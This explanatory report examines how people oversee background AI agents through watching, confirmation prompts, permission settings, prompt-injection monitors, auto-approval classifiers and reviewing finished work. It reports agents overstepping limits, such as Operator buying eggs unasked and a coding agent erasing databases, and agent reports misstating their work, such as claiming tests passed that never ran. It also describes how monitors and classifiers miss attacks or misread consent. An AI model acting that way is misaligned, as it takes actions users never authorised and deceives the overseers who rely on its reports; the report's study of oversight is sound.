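**Running several tasks at once** makes all four conditions harder to meet. A person with three agents can look closely at only one screen at a time, so at least two thirds of the agents' work goes unwatched. Having to recall each agent's task limits how many agents a person can manage, and it can also make them miss a mistake. For example, a user who sees an order for 40 chairs has to remember whether the agent was supposed to furnish a conference room or only compare prices.

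### How often would a glance catch a mistake?

Many people who leave an agent running look in on it from time to time. Suppose a warning sign, such as an unexpected checkout page, stays on the screen for 25 seconds before the agent places the order. The user glances at the screen every ten minutes, and the sign is equally likely to appear at any moment. The chance that a glance falls within those 25 seconds is

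25 / 600 ≈ 4%

To have an even chance of seeing the sign, the user would have to look every 50 seconds, which leaves little time for other work.

The user also needs time to react. If it takes four seconds to read the page, realize that something is wrong and press the stop button, the user has to look at least four seconds before the agent places the order. The table shows how the odds change as agents become faster.

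| How long the sign is visible | Chance that a glance every 10 minutes sees it | Chance that it also leaves time to react | Time to spare for someone watching constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 4.2% | 3.5% | 21 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 0.3% | 0% | None |

The first row corresponds roughly to one step of a typical agent from early 2025. The second corresponds to one step of Claude Opus 5 at low effort, which had the fastest steps in the late-2026 timings. A mode that made its steps 2.5 times as fast would bring it close to the last row, where even a user who watches constantly reacts too late.

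Slow agents were tiresome to watch, but their slowness gave people time to intervene. Faster steps reduce that time, and so does grouping actions, because the agent may submit a form before the user can see what it typed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) says that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers agent failures a distinctive risk because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

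Glances work much better for problems that last, such as an agent repeatedly clicking the wrong button. When Operator looked for milk in Des Moines for a customer in San Francisco, the wrong city affected everything that followed. If a user looks in every ten minutes, a problem that stays visible for five minutes has a 50% chance of being on screen when they look, and one that lasts ten minutes is certain to be. That user will catch most of the long detours, after some wasted running time, but will miss nearly all the sudden irreversible steps.

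Some steps that look final can also be undone. If a shop lets customers cancel an order within ten minutes, a user who checks on the agent every ten minutes would see a mistaken order just in time to cancel it. An alert like the one from Fowler's card app would reach the user sooner.

### What people do when they could watch

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents over months of ordinary work comes from programming. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers rarely watched the agents work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. One said that following and criticizing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

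Instead of watching the agent work, the developers focused on preparing for the run and checking the result. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and agreed on a plan with it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't watch because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. A glance, or a look at the final code, seemed to be enough.

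The developers did notice some indirect signs of trouble, such as unusually long runs. One had found that an agent "starts doing random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. People who are busy elsewhere can use this sign because they only need to check how long the agent has been running. But it wouldn't have helped Fowler, because buying eggs without permission doesn't make a run take longer.

Even developers who noticed a problem found it hard to correct an agent partway through. One said that redirecting it didn't work, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. Restarting is acceptable for a code draft but less useful when the agent has already done something irreversible. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that erased databases.

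Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who warn that longer, more complex tasks may need a different kind of oversight. People who supervise GUI agents may also have more reason to watch than developers do, because a developer can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it, while a customer may read an unwanted email within a minute of the agent sending it.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described similar habits. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Another gave an agent instructions, did something else and came back to look at what it had built. A third at first examined the AI's work but became "mindless" after seeing that it did a good job.

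Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could have every action approved automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

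The interruptions show that some users were paying attention, but they are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds. Many people will watch a screen for that long, if only because it isn't worth starting anything else, so this is weak evidence of whether they would watch a GUI agent for 15 minutes. Anthropic's data from other companies' agents suggests that people supervise agents less as tasks get harder. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

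Some products are now meant for jobs too long for anyone to watch. In July 2026, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Work could "stay with a project for hours if needed" (Ars Technica, *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, 2026).

### Was watching ever reliable?

If people miss most of an agent's mistakes even when they watch it, they don't lose much when they stop watching. This is the best oversight argument for background agents, and a fair amount of evidence supports it.

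The most relevant experiment, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gave a GUI agent ordinary tasks, such as buying a product or subscribing to a video channel, on 16 websites built for the study. Each website contained a different dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the customer's data.

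Each of the 22 participants did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

On ten of the 16 sites, participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. Much of the improvement came from Operator itself, which avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites when it ran without a supervisor. On the other five, it stopped to ask the user what to do, so those sites are the best test of what the person adds.

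| Manipulation | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Account that only seems to be required | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

On average, supervisors avoided these five manipulations about half the time, compared with a third of the time when they worked alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people can account for a difference of 15 percentage points.

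People also reported noticing a manipulation in fewer tasks when they supervised Operator (34%) than when they worked alone (41%). While supervising, several looked only at the product Operator had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why Operator had done something. Eight described switching between its written plan and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. These participants had only one agent to supervise and no other work to do.

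They still did fairly well, partly because they were cautious. Many stopped the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them from manipulations they hadn't recognized. But the study counted an abandoned task as a success if it avoided the manipulation, and a customer who wanted the product might not consider that a success.

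Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much worse result from a larger experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% among testers who had already answered more than 50 requests.

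This failure is harder to excuse than Fowler's. The agent had stopped with the command on the screen, and the testers had as long as they liked to read it. They met the first condition and had time for the fourth, but they either didn't notice the danger or didn't understand it.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at reviewing them. The testers also knew that they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But in ordinary use, Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. They seem to pay more attention to occasional questions about what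 they want than to repeated requests to run commands.

### Why attention fades

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarizes one of these ironies: the more reliable a system becomes, the less often a person has to take over, and the less practice they have when they do. Someone who has let an agent file expense claims for a year may no longer remember how the portal works. The agent will probably get stuck on an unusual claim, which would be hard even for someone who files claims regularly.

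Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covers a related problem, automation complacency, in which people stop properly checking a system that is usually right. They found it in both experts and novices, and training and instructions did little to prevent it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention.

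That explanation fits background agents well. People have limited attention and tend to give less of it to tasks a machine is handling, which is what background execution is meant to allow. When Google advised users to supervise Mariner closely on important tasks, it was therefore asking them to forgo the product's main benefit on those tasks.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) notes that GUI agents are particularly hard to supervise when they are good but imperfect. People quickly learn to distrust an agent that fails half the time, but they see little reason to check the next booking from an agent that gets 19 out of 20 right.

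Seeing an agent fail may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people do six programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions contained hidden defects, and two others visibly failed an automatic check. Participants found and fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had done one trouble-free task in between.

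These groups are small, and earlier failures made no difference overall. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They also checked only finished code, and watching an agent write code is a separate skill with its own errors. Still, if one good result relaxes people again, a scare like Fowler's may keep them watching for only a few tasks.

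### What an unreliable watcher is worth

A user who catches only half of an agent's mistakes still prevents some damage, and even the 5% of tired testers who refused the dangerous command would have prevented some. Unreliable watching therefore has some value, but that value has to justify the time it takes.

A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a task takes 15 minutes to run and one run in 20 contains an irreversible mistake. A user who watches every run from start to finish stops half of these mistakes, about the rate for the five manipulations that Operator left to its supervisors. The user then prevents one mistake in every 40 runs, at a cost of

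40 × 15 minutes = 10 hours

Ten hours of watching to prevent one mistake is far too much when the task is buying a box of eggs, but it may be reasonable when the task could send a customer's medical records to the wrong address. If the user is as inattentive as the tired testers, who caught 5% of mistakes, preventing one takes 100 hours, which is worthwhile for few everyday tasks.

Glancing at the agent every ten minutes takes slightly more of the user's time per prevented mistake than watching continuously. A run involves an average of 1.5 glances, and switching over and back takes half a minute each time, for a total of 45 seconds. If only 4% of glances come at the right moment, and the user recognizes half of the mistakes they see, glancing prevents one mistake in about 1,000 runs, or one for about every 12.5 hours spent. Glancing is useful for checking whether the agent is stuck, but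 it is a poor way to prevent a bad purchase.

Watching only at the right moment takes far less time. If the checkout is the only dangerous part of a task, and the user watches just those two minutes with the same success rate, each prevented mistake takes 80 minutes of watching. But a user who has left can't judge when to look. A safeguard that pauses the agent before it places the order can solve that problem if it works, but the one Fowler relied on didn't.

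In some tasks, users lose little by not watching, because there is hardly any harm for them to prevent. MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent* describes an agent that spent an hour reading 33 issues of a newsletter on a members' website without interrupting its user. The agent might have misread something, but the user could check its report afterwards, and the task didn't require it to buy, send or delete anything.

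Anthropic's autonomy study classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by other companies' agents as irreversible, but a long task contains many actions. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, so the same rate would mean two or three irreversible actions per task. The comparison is loose, because nearly half of Anthropic's sample came from software engineering and Claude did the classifying. Still, it suggests that a user could watch only the few irreversible actions in a task if something alerted them before each one.

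As agents improve, watching the whole run becomes harder to justify. If only one run in 200 contained an irreversible mistake, the attentive user in the example would watch for 100 hours to prevent one. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The remaining mistakes may be just as serious as before, and users will have even less reason to expect them.

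## Which checks do products use in place of a watching user?

Few people will watch a 15-minute task to catch two or three risky moments, so most products stop the agent at certain points to ask the user, or have another AI model check its actions. A single task can go through up to six kinds of check, starting with approval of a plan.

### Approving the plan

In March 2026, Anthropic's browser extension had a mode called "Ask before acting". According to *Getting started with Claude in Chrome*, Claude wrote a plan and waited for the user to approve it. Claude then did the task, asking again only if it came to a high-risk action or something outside the plan.

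Asking the user to approve a plan before the task starts works well for background tasks because the user is still at the computer after typing the instruction, so approval causes almost no delay. If the user leaves before approving, the task doesn't start. Claude Code's users also seem to read plans more carefully than other requests.

But the agent writes the plan before it has seen most of the pages. A plan to find the cheapest eggs would not have included the $20 minimum order that came up in Fowler's test of Operator. Approving a plan also can't prevent mistakes in carrying it out, such as picking the wrong date in a calendar.

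Anthropic has since renamed the mode "Manually approve". Claude now asks before each action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The user has more chances to catch a mistake but can't leave Claude unattended.

### Permission for each app or website

Codex and Claude both ask before using an app on the user's computer. In Codex, the user can choose "Always allow", which OpenAI recommends only for apps the user trusts Codex to operate automatically in future. In Claude Code, permission lasts for the current session. Claude Code also warns users about apps that can run commands, open files or change system settings, because approving one gives Claude access to far more than a single window.

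Anthropic blocks Claude from using trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can add other apps to a blocklist. If Claude tries to use a blocked app, it gets an automatic refusal, and the user sees no prompt.

The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent, asks the user to approve websites instead of apps. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes three settings. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting any new site. With "Auto approve", it checks the address and asks only if the site seems unsafe. With "Always allow", it visits sites without asking, which OpenAI advises against.

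If nobody answers a permission request, the agent can't use the app or site. The request may come halfway through a task, for example when an agent filling in a spreadsheet finds that the missing figures are in an email. Permissions from earlier tasks make these delays rarer.

These permissions control where an agent works, but not what it does there. A user who lets Codex open a mail program to find an invoice has also given it access to a program that can send mail. The cloud browser therefore still asks about important actions on sites that the user has approved. Claude's control of desktop apps has weaker protection. Anthropic warns that Claude clicks and types there "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

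### Confirmation before an action with consequences

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran a version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's safety, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were more serious:

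- Operator sent an email to the wrong person.
- It removed labels from large numbers of emails, on two occasions.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

OpenAI then trained Operator to show a confirmation prompt just before such actions. In one example, Operator drafted an email requesting a password reset and asked whether to send it, with the draft visible in the browser. Across 607 test tasks, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

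OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. This probably assumes that users notice nearly every mistake when the agent asks for confirmation. If they noticed only half, prompts that appear 92% of the time would prevent 46% of the mistakes.

The other 8% of cases matter too. A few weeks after OpenAI published these results, Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported that the next product, ChatGPT agent, asked at a similar overall rate of 91%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. But in tests of the most serious actions, ChatGPT agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

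The current cloud browser asks in the chat before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. If nobody answers, the task waits. According to the AI Agent Index, an MIT database of agent products, ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue without an answer to its less important questions.

A confirmation prompt fails if the user can't see the mistake in it. For example, a user may approve an email to "Anna" without noticing that it is the wrong Anna. Confirmation also fails if the agent doesn't recognize that an action is important and so doesn't ask, which is a weakness of using the same model to act and to decide when to ask.

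Codex always needs approval to use a connected app's tool if the app labels that tool as destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Buttons on a screen usually have no such label. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click is a very simple action but can still confirm a destructive operation.

### Taking over for passwords and payments

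Operator and ChatGPT agent asked the user to take over the remote browser for logins. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser did not support logins at first. In July 2026, OpenAI told users that a task would stop if a site required them to sign in or pay. Notebookcheck reported that the company added a sign-in form on 25 August.

When the agent reaches a login page, the user now sees the form, the website's address and a preview of the page. A separate AI model first checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to steal passwords with a fake page. The user's password goes straight to the remote browser, and the model operating the browser never receives it. The task pauses until the user signs in.

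The handover doesn't always go smoothly. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had more success signing in from an iPhone than from a Mac. One site also required a takeover and several rounds of CAPTCHAs. Both logins then worked from the Mac too, because the cloud browser had stayed signed in.

The handover therefore protects the password but doesn't stop the agent from using the account again without involving the user.

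Saved payment cards cause the same problem. Operator was supposed to hand over control when a site needed payment details, but Instacart already had Fowler's card on file, so no details were needed. In January 2025, the software developer Simon Willison recommended that users let Operator get as far as the checkout, enter the card details themselves, and wipe the session immediately afterwards. This prevents the agent from paying while the user is away, but the user has to come back for every purchase.

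### A monitor that pauses the task

Web pages and emails can contain instructions meant to hijack an agent, such as a message telling it to forward the user's files. This is called prompt injection. Operator had a second AI model that monitored the screen for such attacks and paused the task if it found one. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor missed one of 77 attacks and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

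Willison recorded one such false alarm, from a screenshot shared by Miles Brundage. A user was making a meme with Operator and had chosen the caption "I can assist with any user request". The monitor flagged the caption as a possible instruction to the agent. Operator stopped and asked the user to choose between "Keep paused" and "Mark safe and resume".

A watching user could fix this with one click, but one who had left for an hour would return to find the meme unfinished.

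The test results correspond to one false alarm in about 300 harmless screens. If each screen carried the same independent risk, a task with 50 screens would have a 15% chance of at least one unnecessary pause:

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50 ≈ 15%

The risk probably varies a lot by task. Reading articles about AI agents might trigger the monitor repeatedly, while most shopping tasks would never trigger it.

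The monitor looks for attacks, so it can't catch ordinary mistakes like the egg purchase, which Operator made without being hijacked by anything on the grocery site. New attacks can also get past the monitor. After testers found some, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, but an attacker who finds a new method first could use it until the company notices.

### Sites where the user has to stay

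Operator's strictest check was watch mode. On sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and it stayed paused until the user returned. It displayed a message that the site handled sensitive data, with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". Although Operator ran on a remote machine, the user had to watch it on these sites as they would a foreground agent.

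ChatGPT agent kept watch mode when it launched in July 2025. Once the agent began using a sensitive account, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode applied for the rest of the task. OpenAI said it might revisit this after seeing how people used the product and improving other safeguards.

In October, Atlas applied a similar rule to banks and other sensitive sites, where users had to keep the tab active. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained the rule in a statement that OKX reposted. A day earlier, Willison had complained that Atlas's main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch carefully all the time.

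OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work and scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. The instructions for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser describe site permissions, sign-ins and confirmations, but no watch mode. According to these instructions, tasks can continue after the user closes the computer. Some of the suggested tasks involve private accounts, such as comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software.

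Codex's documentation only advises users to "stay present" for payments, passwords and security settings, and its locked mode is even meant for times when the user is away from the Mac. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude's computer control for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. In the browser, Claude asks for permission before it visits financial sites, but a user can grant permission and then leave.

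These products therefore seem to have largely stopped requiring the user to be present as they moved to background work. That requirement was hard to combine with background work, because a user can't keep a tab active after closing the laptop.

Losing the watching user probably matters least for purchases, since a confirmation prompt can still stop the agent at the last step. It matters more for harm that has no obvious last step, such as an agent copying a private address from an email into a search box. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a partial replacement, in which ChatGPT asks the user immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the task. Watch mode could keep the page open, but it couldn't guarantee that the user was paying attention either.

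### What prompts cost

Each prompt lets the user stop a mistake, but the agent may have to wait for a reply. Suppose a 15-minute task includes three prompts, and the user checks for them every ten minutes. The agent waits an average of five minutes per prompt, so the task takes 30 minutes on average. If phone notifications cut each wait to one minute, the task takes 18 minutes, but the user has to interrupt other work three times.

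Coding agents can ask for approval far more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that when Claude Code asks before every change or command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

People who see that many prompts tend to approve nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and in August the company reported 97%. Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently, so they don't necessarily show a rise.

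Users' settings are better evidence than approval rates that people were tired of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either skipped all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system). Being asked about everything had led many users to turn the checks off entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off.

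### Letting another model approve

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, handles most approvals instead of the user. A fast filter first checks each potentially risky action. If the filter flags it, the classifier reasons about it more carefully before allowing or blocking it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might make a bad action sound reasonable.

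When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it cannot ask, it shuts down.

False alarms are much less disruptive in auto mode than they were in Operator. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, about the same rate at which Operator's monitor flagged harmless screens. But after a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually has to make only one more attempt, whereas Operator stopped until its user came back.

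Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, though. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not give permission to overwrite its history. Fowler's permission to add more eggs to see the final price would be easy to misread in the same way. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a separate test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

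Among sessions from ordinary use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result favours auto mode but is hard to interpret, because users chose the mode themselves and may have done different kinds of work in each.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection, including in tasks where they operated a browser through screenshots. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before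 Anthropic published these results, so the current figure may be different.

Automatic approval has since spread from coding to GUI agents. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says a classifier now checks whether actions such as opening a new website or typing into a page match the user's original request. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its apps. OpenAI offers Auto-review in the ChatGPT desktop app, but users have to enable it first. OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that Auto-review "can make mistakes".

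A classifier's good results in coding may not fully carry over to GUI agents. A command to delete a folder names the folder, but to judge a click 210 pixels across and 237 down, the classifier also needs to know which button is there.

### Which actions need a prompt most?

People stop reading confirmation prompts when they see too many, so products should save them for actions that are hard to undo. SAP's *Confirmation Step*, a design guideline for the company's AI assistant, recommends asking before high-stakes or irreversible actions but not before ones that users can easily undo.

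Operator's errors show that it isn't always obvious which actions those are. A user can correct the date of a medication reminder in seconds, but only if they notice the mistake before missing a dose. Restoring a label to an email is just as easy, but after a bulk removal the user may not know which emails had it. The table applies the rule to some common actions.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Suitable check |
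|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, filling a cart, drafting an email | Yes, or there is nothing to undo | No prompt |
| Changing many files or labels at once | Yes, with a record of how they were before | Save a record first, or ask |
| Setting a reminder | Yes, if the user notices in time | Ask if missing it would be serious |
| Paying or booking | Sometimes, for a limited time | Ask, showing the item, date and total |
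| Sending a message or sharing a file | Not once someone has read it | Ask, showing the recipient and the content |
| Deleting something permanently | No | Always ask |

In Claude Cowork, Claude must get the user's explicit permission before permanently deleting any file. An agent can often avoid asking by choosing an action the user can undo, such as moving a file to the trash or saving an email as a draft.

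When an agent must ask for approval, it can do everything else first. One of OpenAI's suggested tasks for the cloud browser is to find an appointment at the DMV, the US driver licensing office, and prepare the booking for approval. A user who returns an hour later only has to decide whether to approve it. The appointment may be gone by then, so a user in a hurry might do better to authorize the agent in advance to book any slot before Friday.

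## Can reviewing a finished task make up for not watching it?

Confirmation prompts and automatic checks stop only the actions that a model or a product's designers recognize as risky. The user discovers everything else afterwards. Review has one advantage over watching, because the user can give a finished task their full attention, but by then the agent has already acted.

A returning user can look at the result, such as a filled cart or a spreadsheet, and usually at a short summary from the agent. Many products also keep a trace, which records the agent's plan, actions and explanations, often with screenshots.

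### How much does the agent's summary leave out?

Summaries like the one Mariner's testers asked for are quick to read. But the model that did the work usually writes them, and it can leave out or misstate important things.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in thousands of real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report scored 0.2 out of 1 at reconstructing the kinds of actions in the log.

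Users don't need to read about every action, but some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support, such as that all tests had passed when the agent had never run any. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to describe the plan instead of the actual work. Reports left out nearly as much when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later had to correct it, so missing detail is not a useful sign that the code needs correcting.

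These were all programming sessions, but the GUI agents in Artificial Analysis's office test also tended to report flawed work as done.

### Checking the result and checking the process

A user reviewing a finished task can check both the result (whether they got what they wanted) and the process (what the agent did along the way). *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores these separately. For example, an agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page passes on process and fails on result.

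An agent can also buy the right product but add a warranty that the user never requested. Rosset and colleagues search each run for such side effects, because a list of the user's requirements can't cover everything that might go wrong. The warranty would appear on a receipt, but if the agent had typed the user's address into the wrong website, only the trace would show it.

Most participants in Microsoft's first study of Magentic-UI wanted to do other things while the agent worked, and the study has examples of both problems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let the 12 participants edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the table shows errors that the person and agent made together. The counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

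| Task | Wrong attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart was missing an item |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer examples |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent guessed the youth price |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Looking at the cart would have shown the mistake in seconds, but reading the trace more carefully would not have helped, because the trace was wrong.

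For the aquarium task, looking at the result is not enough, because the dollar amount it gives can look plausible even if the ticket prices behind it are wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

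### Three ways to present a finished task

For a second study, the researchers designed three shorter alternatives to the full trace:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family won't bring guests.

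Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged finished tasks with each design. Two of the three answers per design were wrong. Participants always had access to the full trace too.

| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

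Specification did best but took longest, partly because participants lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and went back to the full trace more often. Each design had its own set of tasks, so some of the differences between designs may come from how hard the tasks were.

The review times include thinking aloud and filling in answers, so an ordinary review would probably be quicker. Even so, a review this long would use up all the time saved on a five-minute task.

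### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The researchers then combined the best parts of these designs in one interface. It placed the requirements and assumptions below the trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

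| Average result | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they recognized a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in the data. Participants recognized wrong answers about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so

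(229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.67

A small correction for the sample size brings this to −0.65. The minus sign means the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

With only 12 participants, all three estimates are very uncertain. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on either. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Some participants also gave more than one of the averaged answers, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

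The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants judged right answers better. With the ordinary trace, they wrongly rejected two of them.

People may do worse in everyday use. These participants knew their job was to look for errors, and half of the answers contained one. Several said they wouldn't put as much effort into an ordinary low-stakes task.

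### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct answer. To calculate the aquarium savings, an agent should open the website, find the prices of tickets and passes, and compare the totals. An agent that guesses one of the prices follows almost the same steps. The flowchart showed those steps most prominently, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

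The full trace might mention the guess, but the user has to find it among many routine actions. Nine of the 12 people in the first study complained that the traces were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. A short summary omits the routine actions but may omit the guess too. Both cover only what the agent did, so neither reveals a better source that the agent never opened.

Another weakness of the final interface was that its notes, which the researchers wrote by hand, repeated the agent's claims even when they were false. If an agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

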